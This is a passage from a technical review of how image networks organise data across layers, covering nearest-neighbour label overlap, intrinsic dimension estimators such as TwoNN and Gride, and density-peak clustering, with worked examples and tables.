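The main results use k = 30, a tenth of the images in each class. Doimo and colleagues found much the same curves over a wide range of k, but at k = 300 the transition was no longer clear. A list of 300 neighbours is as long as a whole class, so it includes images well outside any small group that has just formed. The curves also barely changed with N when the ratio of classes to images per class stayed the same and k remained a tenth of the class size.

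These settings affect the value of an overlap more than they affect the shape of its curve. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Scores rose as k went from 1 to 100, as expected, because the chance level also rises, reaching 100/1,023 ≈ 0.1. Scores remained fairly stable when k/N stayed at about 0.01, from one neighbour among 102 images to ten among 1,024. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without both k and N, although calibrating against a chance baseline helps.

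The data set also matters. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet152 separately on several sets of images:

| Training images | Label overlap in the raw pixels | Change through the layers |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.78 | Reaches 1 by layer 34 |
| MNIST digits, shrunk and moved to random positions | 0.17 | Starts to rise at layer 34, gradually |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | Higher than for ImageNet | Starts to rise at layer 34, gradually |
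| ImageNet | Near zero | Rises sharply after layer 142 |

Doimo attributes the difference to ImageNet's many levels of categories, which take more steps to separate. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in other ways. The three easier sets have ten classes each, so their chance level is about 0.1 instead of 0.003, and their images contain less detail. Training the same network on ten ImageNet classes would show how much of the sharpness comes from the number of classes. Whatever the cause, a smooth curve on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about networks trained on ImageNet.

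### Current image encoders

Nobody seems to have repeated the ImageNet label-overlap measurement layer by layer on a current encoder such as DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. Several studies come close, and they disagree about how abrupt the change is.

*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared large versions of DINOv2, ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network), a supervised vision transformer and iGPT. It used information imbalance, which measures how highly an image's nearest neighbour in one layer ranks among its neighbours in another. Representations changed smoothly from layer to layer in the transformers but irregularly in ConvNeXt, where similarity to the middle layer repeatedly fell and recovered.

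They also counted labels shared among ten nearest neighbours, using the names that several people had given to each image. This test covered only 50 images and three layers (early, middle and late). Agreement rose with depth in every model except iGPT, where it was highest in the middle layer, as in the older measurements.

Another test used labels for edge density, colour warmth and texture. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of these labels with it, compared with 15.2% by chance. The share fell in the later layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. So neighbourhoods may be well ordered by other properties even when their overlap with class labels is near zero.

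Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, did report a jump in a transformer. They clustered patch tokens from four vision transformers of the same design. In the supervised model, the agreement between clusters and class labels rose suddenly at layer 10 of 12, a change they also called nucleation. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, which learned without class labels, the change was smoother and centred on layers 6 and 7. However, they compressed the data with UMAP before clustering, and in the supervised model this distorted distances much more from layer 8 onwards, so part of the jump could come from the method.

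*Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) classified single patches by their nearest neighbours and got different results. A supervised transformer and DINO improved slowly up to layer 8 and then levelled off. DINOv2 improved late and steeply on the harder categories. For buses, its IoU rose from 0.059 at layer 9 to 0.729 at layer 12. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) also found a sharp change in the final layers of a 12-block transformer, where images moved much closer to their class average.

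The evidence for the DINOv3 model comes from linear classifiers, and *DINOv3* reports that their accuracy rises smoothly with depth. Label overlap could still jump, since ResNet152 shows both a smooth rise in classifier accuracy and a jump in label overlap.

Herbst and colleagues come closest to a neighbour count on current encoders. They measured the neighbour overlap between every layer of one vision model and every layer of another. The layers form three broad blocks with overlaps above 0.3, and the overlap peaks at 0.538 among the later layers, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Their images have captions but no class labels. Running the same calculation on ImageNet would produce the neighbour lists needed for the missing label-overlap curves with almost no extra work.

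## Estimating how many dimensions the data occupy

Neighbour counts use only the order of the distances between images. The sizes of the distances can be used to estimate the intrinsic dimension d, the number of independent directions in which the images vary locally. Density estimates need d as an input.

A sheet of paper rolled into a loose scroll takes up three-dimensional space, and PCA would need three axes to describe it. But any point on the sheet can be located with two numbers, its distances from the left and bottom edges measured along the paper, so the sheet has an intrinsic dimension of 2. The apparent dimension also depends on scale. At distances below a tenth of a millimetre, the paper has a thickness and is three-dimensional. From across a large room, the scroll looks like a line.

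### From two distances to a dimension

The most common estimator for hidden layers is TwoNN, which uses only each image's two nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, derived it from the way volume grows with distance. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from an image to its first and second neighbours, and suppose that the density of images is constant out to $r_2$. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The probability that it lies within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre is the ratio of two volumes:

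$$\Pr\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\ge\mu\right)=\frac{(r_2/\mu)^d}{r_2^{\,d}}=\mu^{-d}$$

The density has cancelled out, so it may differ from one part of the cloud to another as long as it is nearly constant around each image. If $\mu_i$ is the ratio for image $i$, its probability density is $d\,\mu_i^{-d-1}$. Treating the N ratios as independent, the value of d that makes them most likely is

$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\mu_i}$$

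Suppose four images have ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02 and 1.08. Their natural logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.0198 and 0.0770, which add up to 0.2409, so the estimate is 4/0.2409 ≈ 16.6. The standard error is about $\hat d/\sqrt N$, which is half the estimate for four images but 0.3% of it for 90,000.

In high dimensions, the ratio of the distances from an image to its second and first nearest neighbours is close to 1, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is less than 3.5% farther away than the first for half of all images.

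Facco and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithms instead of using the formula above, and leave out the 10% of images with the largest ratios. On a 20-dimensional data set with many extreme points, this changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. On 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet, the estimate was 2.01 either way.

### Larger scales and farther neighbours

With more images, the nearest neighbours are closer, so TwoNN estimates the data's dimension at a smaller scale. Facco and colleagues illustrated this with 50,000 points on a plane, with slight noise added in 20 other directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2. Larger subsamples gave higher values because neighbouring points were close enough for the noise to affect the estimate. The researchers recommend repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller random subsamples and looking for a plateau, a range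 of sample sizes over which the estimate barely changes. For 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, they found a plateau at 13.4 between 300 and 500 images, while the full set gave a higher value.

Subsampling wastes data, and some points still have unusually close neighbours. Gride, which Doimo describes in the thesis, keeps all the images and increases the scale by using farther neighbours. It replaces $r_2/r_1$ with $\mu=r_{2k}/r_k$, the ratio of the distances to neighbours 2k and k. The density of this ratio is

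$$p(\mu\mid d)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\;\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, here a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With k = 1 the formula reduces to TwoNN's. For larger k, a program finds the most likely d numerically. The idea is easiest to see when k is large. A ball that contains 2k neighbours has about twice the volume of one that contains k, so $\mu^d\approx 2$. Random variation in a single neighbour's position matters less to this ratio, which is why Gride resists noise better.

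Doimo compared the estimators on 16,000 points from a noisy spiral, whose true dimension is 1. At a scale where Gride gave 1.006, TwoNN gave 1.3 and four other methods gave between 1.32 and 1.48. For layers with more than 100,000 activations, Gride covers the full range of scales in about half the time because it computes the distances only once.

Neither method is accurate in high dimensions. With 32,000 points spread evenly in a 50-dimensional cube, Gride estimated 34 dimensions from the first and second neighbours and 30 from the 16th and 32nd. A large share of such a cube lies near its boundary, where points have no neighbours on one side. The error bars don't account for this bias. For example, Gride with k = 256 gave 1.930 ± 0.001 for two-dimensional data.

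### The rise and fall across layers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They used 500 images from each of ImageNet's seven largest classes, estimated d for each class and averaged the results. In nearly all the networks, the dimension rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the VGG networks and ResNets, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. It rose less in AlexNet. At the output, the dimension was often around ten.

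The estimates are far below the number of activations and well below those from PCA. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the estimate was about 18, but it took about 200 principal components to cover 90% of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the images lie on a curved surface, like the rolled-up sheet.

They then compared the last hidden layers of the networks, using about 2,000 training images from all classes. The dimension ranged from about 12 in ResNet152 to 25 in AlexNet. Its correlation with the top-5 error on test images (how often the correct class isn't among the network's five best guesses) was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets alone. So networks whose last hidden layer had a lower dimension made fewer mistakes on new images, even though the dimension was estimated from training images without using labels.

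Two controls suggest that the shape of the curve depends on what a network has learned. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the dimension was low and nearly constant across the layers. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the dimension grew considerably in its second half.

Doimo's measurements on ResNet152, with 90,000 images, complicate the first control. In the trained network, the dimension again rises and then falls, peaking at layer 34, where the extreme hubs also occur. But in the untrained network, the dimension also falls, from 45 after the first convolution to 18 at the end, so a falling curve does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. Training adds the peak, which forms within the first 8 to 13 of 90 passes through the data.

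The link with accuracy also disappears within a single network. Doimo estimated the dimension of each of the 895 ImageNet classes with 1,300 training images in ResNet152's output. The values ranged from 13 to 29, with an average of 19, and had almost no correlation with the network's accuracy on each class. The accuracies were measured on training images, which may have hidden a weak relationship. Still, low dimension seems to be a feature of good networks rather than a sign of which classes a given network classifies well.

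### Two humps in iGPT

Doimo also used Gride, with the second and fourth neighbours, to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the layers in three sizes of iGPT. Across the layers, the dimension peaks once in the small model, much like in a ResNet, and twice in the medium and large models.

In the large model, the first hump, around layer 12, is complete after 260,000 of about a million training steps. The second forms between then and the end of training, as the dimension at block 41 rises from 24.3 to 28 and the lowest value in the dip, near block 23, falls slightly from 25 to 24.2. The dip is close to layer 20, where label overlap is highest. Doimo hypothesizes that the network first learns the abstractions it needs and later refines the details of its images.

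A low dimension alone doesn't show which layers hold class information. In iGPT, the dimension is also low at the input and the output, where label overlap is near zero. The dip is useful because it lies between two humps, but confirming that the layers there group images by class still required labels.

### The Lipschitz objection

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these curves do not show the intrinsic dimension at all. Their argument has four premises:

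1. Each layer is a *Lipschitz map*. This means that there is a fixed number $L$ such that the layer never makes the distance between two inputs more than $L$ times larger.
2. A Lipschitz map cannot raise the dimension of the data.
3. TwoNN, Gride and similar methods are estimators of that dimension.
4. In the early layers of trained networks, the estimates rise.

If the first two premises are true, the real dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, so estimates that rise can't be tracking it. Underestimating by a consistent amount wouldn't explain the rise either, because the estimates would still fall or stay level with the real dimension.

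The first premise holds for image networks. Convolutions, pooling, normalisation and the usual activation functions are Lipschitz. Standard attention is not Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, but it is on bounded ones, and pixel values are bounded.

The second premise depends on the definition of dimension. Schulte and Rügamer use the *pointwise dimension*. If $m(x,r)$ is the fraction of the data within distance $r$ of a point $x$, then

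$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log m(x,r)}{\log r}$$

On a flat sheet, halving a small radius leaves a quarter of the data inside it, which gives 2. Now apply a layer $f$. Everything within $r$ of $x$ ends up within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so the larger ball in the new layer contains at least as much of the data. Writing $m'$ for the fraction in the new layer, and taking $r$ small enough that $Lr$ is below 1,

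$$\frac{\log m'(f(x),Lr)}{\log (Lr)}\;\le\;\frac{\log m(x,r)}{\log r+\log L}$$

As $r$ shrinks to zero, $\log r$ goes to minus infinity and the constant $\log L$ becomes negligible. The right-hand side then approaches the old dimension and the left-hand side approaches the new one, so the new dimension is no higher than the old one.

Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN and a related estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it increased. They also checked whether the rise in the estimates could come from mixing classes that lie on separate surfaces of different dimension. The estimates rose within single ImageNet classes too, which rules out that explanation. This was to be expected, because the 2019 curves were already averages over single classes.

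### Vanishing scale and measurable scale

The theorem is correct, but it applies to the limit as $r$ goes to zero. Estimates use the distance between neighbouring images, which is never close to zero. At such distances $\log L$ can be as large as $\log r$, and the inequality then no longer constrains the estimate.

For example, suppose 1,000 images vary in two features, one spread over a range of 1 and the other over a range of 0.00001. Neighbouring images are about 0.001 apart, so the second feature has almost no effect on the distances, and TwoNN estimates the dimension as about 1. A layer then multiplies the second feature by 100,000. This layer is Lipschitz, and the true dimension is 2 both before and after it, as the theorem allows, but the estimate rises to about 2.

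Ansuini and colleagues had already produced this effect with real images. They added a random amount of brightness to each handwritten digit, the same for every pixel. This stretched the cloud along one direction, and the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to about 3. The digits still varied in all the ways they had before, and a network trained on them reached about 98% accuracy. The small network's curve, which had no initial rise with the original digits, now had a hump like those of the large networks. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) makes the same point about stretched coordinates.

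In the artificial data of *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, the estimated number of dimensions fell steadily with depth, so not every network shows an initial rise.

The most plausible explanation of the rise is therefore that photographs differ mainly in a few properties, such as brightness and contrast, and early layers reduce these differences relative to others. Variation in other directions, which was too small to affect which images are nearest neighbours, then begins to affect the estimate.

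It is also doubtful that anyone wants to know the limit itself. Facco and colleagues gave the example of a large molecule whose atoms can each move slightly in three directions. With unlimited data, an estimator should return three times the number of atoms, which is useless for describing the few large movements the molecule makes. Similarly, independent noise in each pixel of a camera would give photographs a true dimension equal to the number of pixel values. Strictly speaking, though, stored images have rounded pixel values, so there are only finitely many of them and their dimension is zero. Schulte and Rügamer accept this conclusion for text, which consists of discrete tokens, but treat the rounding of pixel values as a technical detail. This is reasonable, but it ignores the smallest scales, much as the estimators do.

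In d dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes $2^d$ times as many points. With d = 20, that is about a million times as many, or roughly 94 billion images instead of 90,000, so collecting more data is not a practical way to reach the limit.

The objection does rule out some common interpretations. A rise in the estimate from 40 to 100 doesn't mean that a layer has created 60 new degrees of freedom, or that its images now need 60 more coordinates to describe them. A fall doesn't prove that the network has discarded information either, because a layer can shrink a feature until it no longer affects the neighbours, and a later layer can enlarge it again.

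A dimension estimate describes the cloud of points only at a stated scale. It gives roughly the number of directions that vary enough to affect the distances between neighbours. This is enough to compare layers on the same images, or a trained network with an untrained one. Density estimates also require it, because the volume of a neighbourhood depends on the dimension at that scale.

### The entropy of the variance spectrum

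Schulte and Rügamer propose that the curves mainly reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. To measure this, they centre the representations, compute the share $p_i$ of the total variance along each principal component, and take the entropy

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy $S$ is 0 if all the variance lies along one direction and $\log 100$ if it is spread equally over 100 directions. Across the layers of four convolutional networks, three vision transformers (two of them DINOv3 models) and three language models, the entropy followed much the same pattern as the estimated dimension.

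The resemblance fits the account above of the early rise, since reducing a dominant direction such as brightness spreads the variance more evenly. But entropy can't be the whole explanation. Ansuini and colleagues generated artificial data from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of VGG-16. The two datasets had the same variance spectrum, and so the same entropy, but TwoNN gave a far higher dimension for the artificial one. The difference must come from the curved or clustered arrangement of the real data, which the spectrum doesn't measure.

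Schulte and Rügamer also note that in the early layers of language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which brings their ratios closer to 1 and raises the estimate. They connect this with a general expansion of the representations, but expansion alone doesn't raise the estimate, because multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the ratios unchanged. The near distances have to grow proportionally more than the far ones, as they do when a layer enlarges small differences between similar inputs.

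### Ranking self-supervised models

Intrinsic dimension can be used to judge networks trained without labels. The standard test is to train a linear classifier on the network's frozen output, which requires labels and a lot of computation. In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) test whether intrinsic dimension can replace this test.

Their method, IdEst, uses the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that joins all the images with the smallest total length. If n images fill a d-dimensional region, the typical gap between neighbours is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$. The tree has n − 1 links, so its length grows roughly as

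$$n\cdot n^{-1/d}=n^{(d-1)/d}$$

IdEst computes the length for random subsamples of increasing size, up to 50,000 images, and plots the logarithm of the length against the logarithm of the subsample size. If the slope is $m$, the dimension is $1/(1-m)$, so a slope of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2. In high dimensions the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the slope, since 0.95 gives 20 and 0.96 gives 25.

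Mordacq and colleagues chose the tree partly because TwoNN can fail badly on evenly spaced points. Along a curve with equal gaps, each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratio of their distances is close to 1 and the estimate goes to infinity. Real images are never so regular, but some self-supervised methods push representations apart until they are spread fairly evenly.

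They compared 33 pretrained models, including versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between IdEst and the accuracy of a linear classifier was −0.74, so models with a lower dimension tended to be more accurate. The correlations were similar on three other data sets, and remained strong when the dimension was estimated on ImageNet and the accuracy was measured on a different data set. The correlation for RankMe, an entropy-based measure of how many linear directions a representation uses, was only 0.49. The Lipschitz theorem doesn't affect these results, because it applies only to successive layers of a single network.

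Mordacq and colleagues also trained networks with many different settings and used each measure to choose one network, without looking at any accuracies. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of each chosen network. Computing LiDAR, the third measure, requires knowing how the training altered the images.

| Training method and network | Range of accuracies available | Chosen by IdEst | Chosen by RankMe | Chosen by LiDAR |
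|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1% | 65.5% | 69.1% | 65.0% |
| DINO, small vision transformer | 48.4–69.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% | 65.5% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 57.9–68.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% | 67.3% |
| I-JEPA, base vision transformer | 49.0–66.5% | 66.4% | 61.9% | 63.4% |

IdEst never selected a poor network, though in two of the four cases its selection was 3.6 percentage points worse than the best network. IdEst took 12.8 minutes for the largest DINOv2 model, while training a linear classifier took 323 minutes.

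The method is uninformative during roughly the first ten passes through the data when training a vision transformer, and it ranks models of similar accuracy poorly. Models trained on images with captions fit the trend least well. The 33 models also differ in size and training data, so the correlation doesn't show that lowering the dimension would improve a model.

During DINO's training, IdEst fell while RankMe rose. The images' representations came to vary in fewer directions locally but spread over more linear directions overall. RankMe's entropy differs slightly from Schulte and Rügamer's, but these opposite trends are further evidence that intrinsic dimension and the spread of variance are separate properties, even if their curves across layers look alike.

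### Reporting an estimate

An estimated dimension is hard to interpret without the conditions of the measurement. A usable report of the dip in large iGPT would be "24.2 near block 23, from 90,000 ImageNet training images in 300 classes, with activations averaged over positions, using Gride with the second and fourth neighbours." The number of images and the choice of neighbours together set the scale at which the dimension is measured, so values from two studies are not directly comparable if either differs. For the same reason, estimates for single classes and for the whole data set belong in separate curves.

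It is best to estimate the dimension at several scales, for example by doubling k repeatedly or halving the sample. One number is enough if the estimates agree, but the report should show the whole range if they change steadily, as they do at the peak in ResNet152. For estimates above about 20, running the same estimator on an artificial sample of the same size and known dimension gives an idea of the bias, which the error bars don't include.

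The same images should also go through an untrained copy of the network. The estimated dimension fell from 45 to 18 in the untrained ResNet152, so a similar fall in a trained network may not be a result of learning.

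## Finding clusters as peaks of probability density

Neighbour counts and dimension estimates don't divide a layer's images into groups. To find groups, Doimo and colleagues used the method introduced in *Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering* (d'Errico, Facco and colleagues, 2018). It treats the images as a sample from a probability density and looks for the density's peaks. Each cluster is a dense region separated from the others by sparser ones. The method needs the distances between images, an estimate of d and a confidence parameter called Z, but not labels or the number of clusters.

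### Density from the distance to the k-th neighbour

Density is the fraction of the images in a region divided by the region's volume. For image $i$, take the ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, at distance $r_{i,k}$:

$$\rho_i=\frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\,r_{i,k}^{\,d}}$$

Here $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, which is 2 on a line and $\pi$ on a plane. The formula uses the intrinsic dimension d instead of the number of activations P because the images lie on or near a d-dimensional surface. A small piece of a smooth surface is almost flat, so the ordinary distance between two nearby images is close to their distance along the surface. Carli, whose doctoral thesis develops density estimators of this kind, notes that using P would spread each image's contribution over thousands of irrelevant directions.

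If the density is constant inside the ball, the statistical error of $\log\rho_i$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.18 for k = 30. A larger k reduces this error but also enlarges the ball, so the density is less likely to be constant inside it.

### From densities to clusters

The rest of the algorithm has five steps. All logarithms are natural ones.

1. **Find the maxima.** Image $i$ is a candidate peak if it is denser than all of its k nearest neighbours and is not itself among the k nearest neighbours of any denser image. The second condition is necessary because the neighbour relation need not be mutual.
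2. **Assign the other images.** Starting with the densest, each remaining image joins the cluster of its nearest neighbour of higher density:

$$c(i)=c(j^*),\qquad j^*=\arg\min_{j:\,\rho_j>\rho_i} r_{ij}$$

3. **Find the borders.** An image $i$ in cluster $\alpha$ is on the border with cluster $\beta$ if one of its k nearest neighbours, $j$, belongs to $\beta$, and no other image in $\alpha$ is closer to $j$.
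4. **Find the saddle points.** The saddle point between two clusters is the densest image on their border $\partial_{\alpha\beta}$, with density

$$\rho_{\alpha\beta}=\max_{i\in\partial_{\alpha\beta}}\rho_i$$

5. **Merge the doubtful peaks.** A finite sample has accidental clumps, so many candidate peaks are not real. Let $\rho_\alpha$ be the density at the peak of cluster $\alpha$. The cluster merges with $\beta$ if

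$$\log\rho_\alpha-\log\rho_{\alpha\beta}<Z\,(\varepsilon_\alpha+\varepsilon_{\alpha\beta}),\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{(k-1)\,k}}$$

where $\varepsilon_\alpha$ and $\varepsilon_{\alpha\beta}$ are the errors of the two log densities.

In the last step, DADApy's *Source code for clustering* takes the pairs that fail the test and first merges the one with the densest saddle point. The peak that rises less above the saddle, relative to the errors, merges into the other. If both clusters bordered a third, the merged cluster keeps the denser of the two saddle points. The program then repeats the test until every remaining peak passes.

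The saddle points also show how the final clusters relate to one another, since a dense saddle means that two clusters almost touch. Doimo defines the dissimilarity of two clusters as

$$S_{\alpha\beta}=\log\rho_{\max}-\log\rho_{\alpha\beta}$$

where $\rho_{\max}$ is the density of the highest peak. Joining the least dissimilar pair again and again produces a tree. After each join, the new branch's log saddle density with any other cluster is the average of the two old values.

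### Ten points on a line

Suppose a layer has one unit, and its activations for ten images are 0, 2, 5, 9, 10, 12, 35, 59, 60 and 61. With k = 2 and d = 1, the density is $2/(10\cdot 2\cdot r)=1/(10r)$, where $r$ is the distance to the second-nearest neighbour.

| Activation | Two nearest | $r$ | Density | Cluster before merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 5 | 5 | 0.020 | A |
| 2 | 0, 5 | 3 | 0.033 | A (peak) |
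| 5 | 2, 9 | 4 | 0.025 | A |
| 9 | 10, 12 | 3 | 0.033 | B |
| 10 | 9, 12 | 2 | 0.050 | B (peak) |
| 12 | 10, 9 | 3 | 0.033 | B |
| 35 | 12, 59 | 24 | 0.004 | B |
| 59 | 60, 61 | 2 | 0.050 | C |
| 60 | 59, 61 | 1 | 0.100 | C (peak) |
| 61 | 60, 59 | 2 | 0.050 | C |

The images at 2, 10 and 60 are denser than both their neighbours, so they are the candidate peaks. The image at 35 joins B because its nearest denser neighbour is the one at 12.

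The saddle point between A and B is the image at 5, which has the image at 9 among its neighbours. The saddle point between B and C is the image at 35. A and C have no border.

For k = 2, the error $\varepsilon$ is $\sqrt{10/2}\approx 2.24$. With Z = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 × (2.24 + 2.24) = 2.24. Peak A rises above its saddle by only $\log(4/3)\approx 0.29$, so A merges with B. B rises above the saddle at 35 by $\log(24/2)\approx 2.48$ and C by $\log(24/1)\approx 3.18$, so both remain separate peaks. The final clusters are the seven images from 0 to 35 and the three from 59 to 61.

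A Z of 0.5 is unusually low. At the more typical value of 1.6, the threshold would be 7.16 and all ten images would form one cluster, although the gap is obvious. Densities estimated from two neighbours are too uncertain to support a stricter test.

### Three versions of the threshold

The published descriptions of the merging test disagree. For k = 30 and Z = 1.6, the settings for ResNet152, they give:

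| Source | Threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|
| d'Errico and colleagues | $Z(\varepsilon_\alpha+\varepsilon_{\alpha\beta})$ | 1.20 |
| Doimo and colleagues | $2Z\sqrt{(4k+2)/[k(k+1)]}$ | 1.16 |
| Doimo | $2Z\sqrt{\varepsilon_\alpha^2+\varepsilon_{\alpha\beta}^2}$ | 1.69 |

The original formula is correct, and the 2020 version is nearly correct. When $k$ is the same for all images, the two errors are equal and sum to $2\varepsilon$, so the 2020 formula differs from the original only in having $k+1$ instead of $k-1$. The thesis adds the squares of the errors but also keeps the factor of 2, which makes the threshold $\sqrt2$ times too large. Glielmo and colleagues give the original form, and DADApy's code uses it.

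The source of the error formula confirms the denominator. It comes from a fit with two unknowns: the log density at the image, and a slope by which the log density changes from each neighbour to the next. The variance of the first unknown is then

$$\frac{\sum l^2}{k\sum l^2-\left(\sum l\right)^2}=\frac{4k+2}{(k-1)\,k}$$

with the sums running over $l=1,\dots,k$. The $k+1$ in the 2020 paper is therefore probably a misprint, and it changes the threshold by only 3%.

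Anyone who implemented the thesis formula as printed would require a peak to be 5.4 times as dense as its saddle point, instead of 3.3 times. But both works report the same agreement between clusters and classes for the ResNet152 analysis they share, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the calculations.

The error from the two-unknown fit is also about twice the plain $1/\sqrt k$. For k = 30, it is 0.37 instead of 0.18. A density estimated with fixed k has no slope to fit, so using the larger error there makes the test stricter than the plain error would at the same Z. Anyone comparing results from different programs should check which error each uses.

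### Choosing Z

Z is only roughly a number of standard deviations, although the documentation of DPA, d'Errico's own Python package, describes it as one. For two independent errors of equal size, the standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, so a threshold of $2Z\varepsilon$ with Z = 1.6 is about 2.3 standard deviations. This figure can't simply be converted into a probability that a peak is false, because the test compares the densest image of a cluster with the densest image on its border, and picking the maximum in both places changes the odds.

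Z sets how strict the analysis is, and Glielmo and colleagues give typical values of 1 to 5. A low Z reveals fainter peaks but also includes more accidental ones. On two interlocking spirals, d'Errico and colleagues found more than two clusters at Z = 1 and Z = 2, and got the best result at Z = 3. At the lower values, the tree of saddle points still showed the two main structures, because pieces of the same spiral had dense saddles between them.

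Running the clustering at several values of Z is a sensible check, because a cluster that persists over a wide range is better evidence of structure than one that appears at a single setting. The extra runs take little time once the distances are available. In the ten-point example, A is separate from B only for Z below about 0.06, whereas C stays separate up to 0.55.

### The effect of a wrong dimension

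For two images $i$ and $j$, the density formula gives

$$\log\rho_i-\log\rho_j=d\,\log\frac{r_{j,k}}{r_{i,k}}$$

If k is fixed, the image with the smaller $r$ is denser whatever d is. The candidate peaks, the assignments, the borders and the saddle points therefore don't depend on d at all. But d multiplies every difference in log density, so it affects which peaks survive the merging test. With the correct threshold of 1.20, a peak survives if the distance to the 30th neighbour is larger at the saddle than at the peak by at least this much:

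| d | Difference in distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7% |
| 20 | 6.2% |
| 50 | 2.4% |
| 100 | 1.2% |

The required difference shrinks because random variation in the distances shrinks. In a cloud of even density, the distance to the 30th neighbour varies by about 18% divided by d, which is 0.9% in 20 dimensions. The test is fair as long as the estimate of d is right. If it is too high, the program exaggerates random variation along with real differences and false peaks survive, and if it is too low, real peaks merge.

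Using a wrong dimension $d'$ instead of the correct $d$ gives the same clusters as using $d$ and changing Z to $Zd/d'$. In the earlier test on a 50-dimensional cube, Gride estimated 34 dimensions, so a nominal Z of 1.6 would act like 1.6 × 50/34 ≈ 2.4. Estimates tend to be too low in high dimensions, which makes the clustering more cautious. Using the number of activations, P, as the dimension would cause the opposite error. At layer 151 of ResNet152, where P = 100,352, a 0.0012% difference in distance would be enough to create a separate cluster.

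Some methods avoid the problem by using only the order of the densities. DeBaCl builds its tree of clusters this way, so the documentation for its *utils.knn_density* function recommends setting the dimension to 1 for high-dimensional data. The order is enough to find nested dense regions, but testing whether a peak is statistically significant also requires the sizes of the differences between densities.

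Doimo observes that more peaks tend to pass the test in layers with a *low* intrinsic dimension. This is consistent with the formula, which describes the effect of entering a larger d for the same cloud, whereas Doimo compares different clouds. If 90,000 images filled a ball evenly, the smaller ball containing a central image's 30 nearest neighbours would have 2% of the full radius in two dimensions, 67% in 20 and 92% in 100. Neighbourhoods in high dimensions are thus nearly as large as the whole cloud, and averaging over them can flatten real peaks and valleys.

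### Letting k vary between images

The best k is larger where the density is nearly constant and smaller where it changes quickly, so a single k is a compromise. The *point-adaptive k-nearest-neighbour estimator* (PAk) sets k separately for each image. d'Errico and colleagues used it in the original version of the clustering method. On 9,684 protein sequences, k ranged from 3 to 170.

For image $i$ and a trial value of k, let $l$ be the next neighbour, number k + 1. PAk computes the volumes $V_i$ and $V_l$ of the balls that reach the k-th neighbour of each, and compares two explanations: either the two images have different densities, or they share one. Twice the difference between the best log likelihoods is

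$$D_k=2k\,\log\frac{(V_i+V_l)^2}{4\,V_iV_l}$$

If the volumes are equal, $D_k$ is zero. PAk raises k one step at a time until $D_k$ reaches 23.93, then keeps the previous k. If the densities were equal, $D_k$ would reach that threshold by chance in about one in a million tests. The test needs 102 neighbours to detect a twofold difference in density, but only 11 to detect a tenfold difference.

Because the test is so strict, the density has usually already begun to change by the time it stops. PAk corrects for this with the two-unknown fit described above. *Statistically Unbiased Free Energy Estimates from Biased Simulations* (2021) sets out the calculation, which uses the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours,

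$$v_{i,l}=\omega_d\left(r_{i,l}^{\,d}-r_{i,l-1}^{\,d}\right)$$

and finds the density and slope that make those volumes most likely.

The errors now differ between images, so the search for peaks has to take them into account. In their article, d'Errico and colleagues rank images by $\log\rho_i+\varepsilon_i$ and say this makes uncertain images less likely to become peaks, but adding the error would make them more likely to become peaks. DADApy's code subtracts the error, which has the effect they describe.

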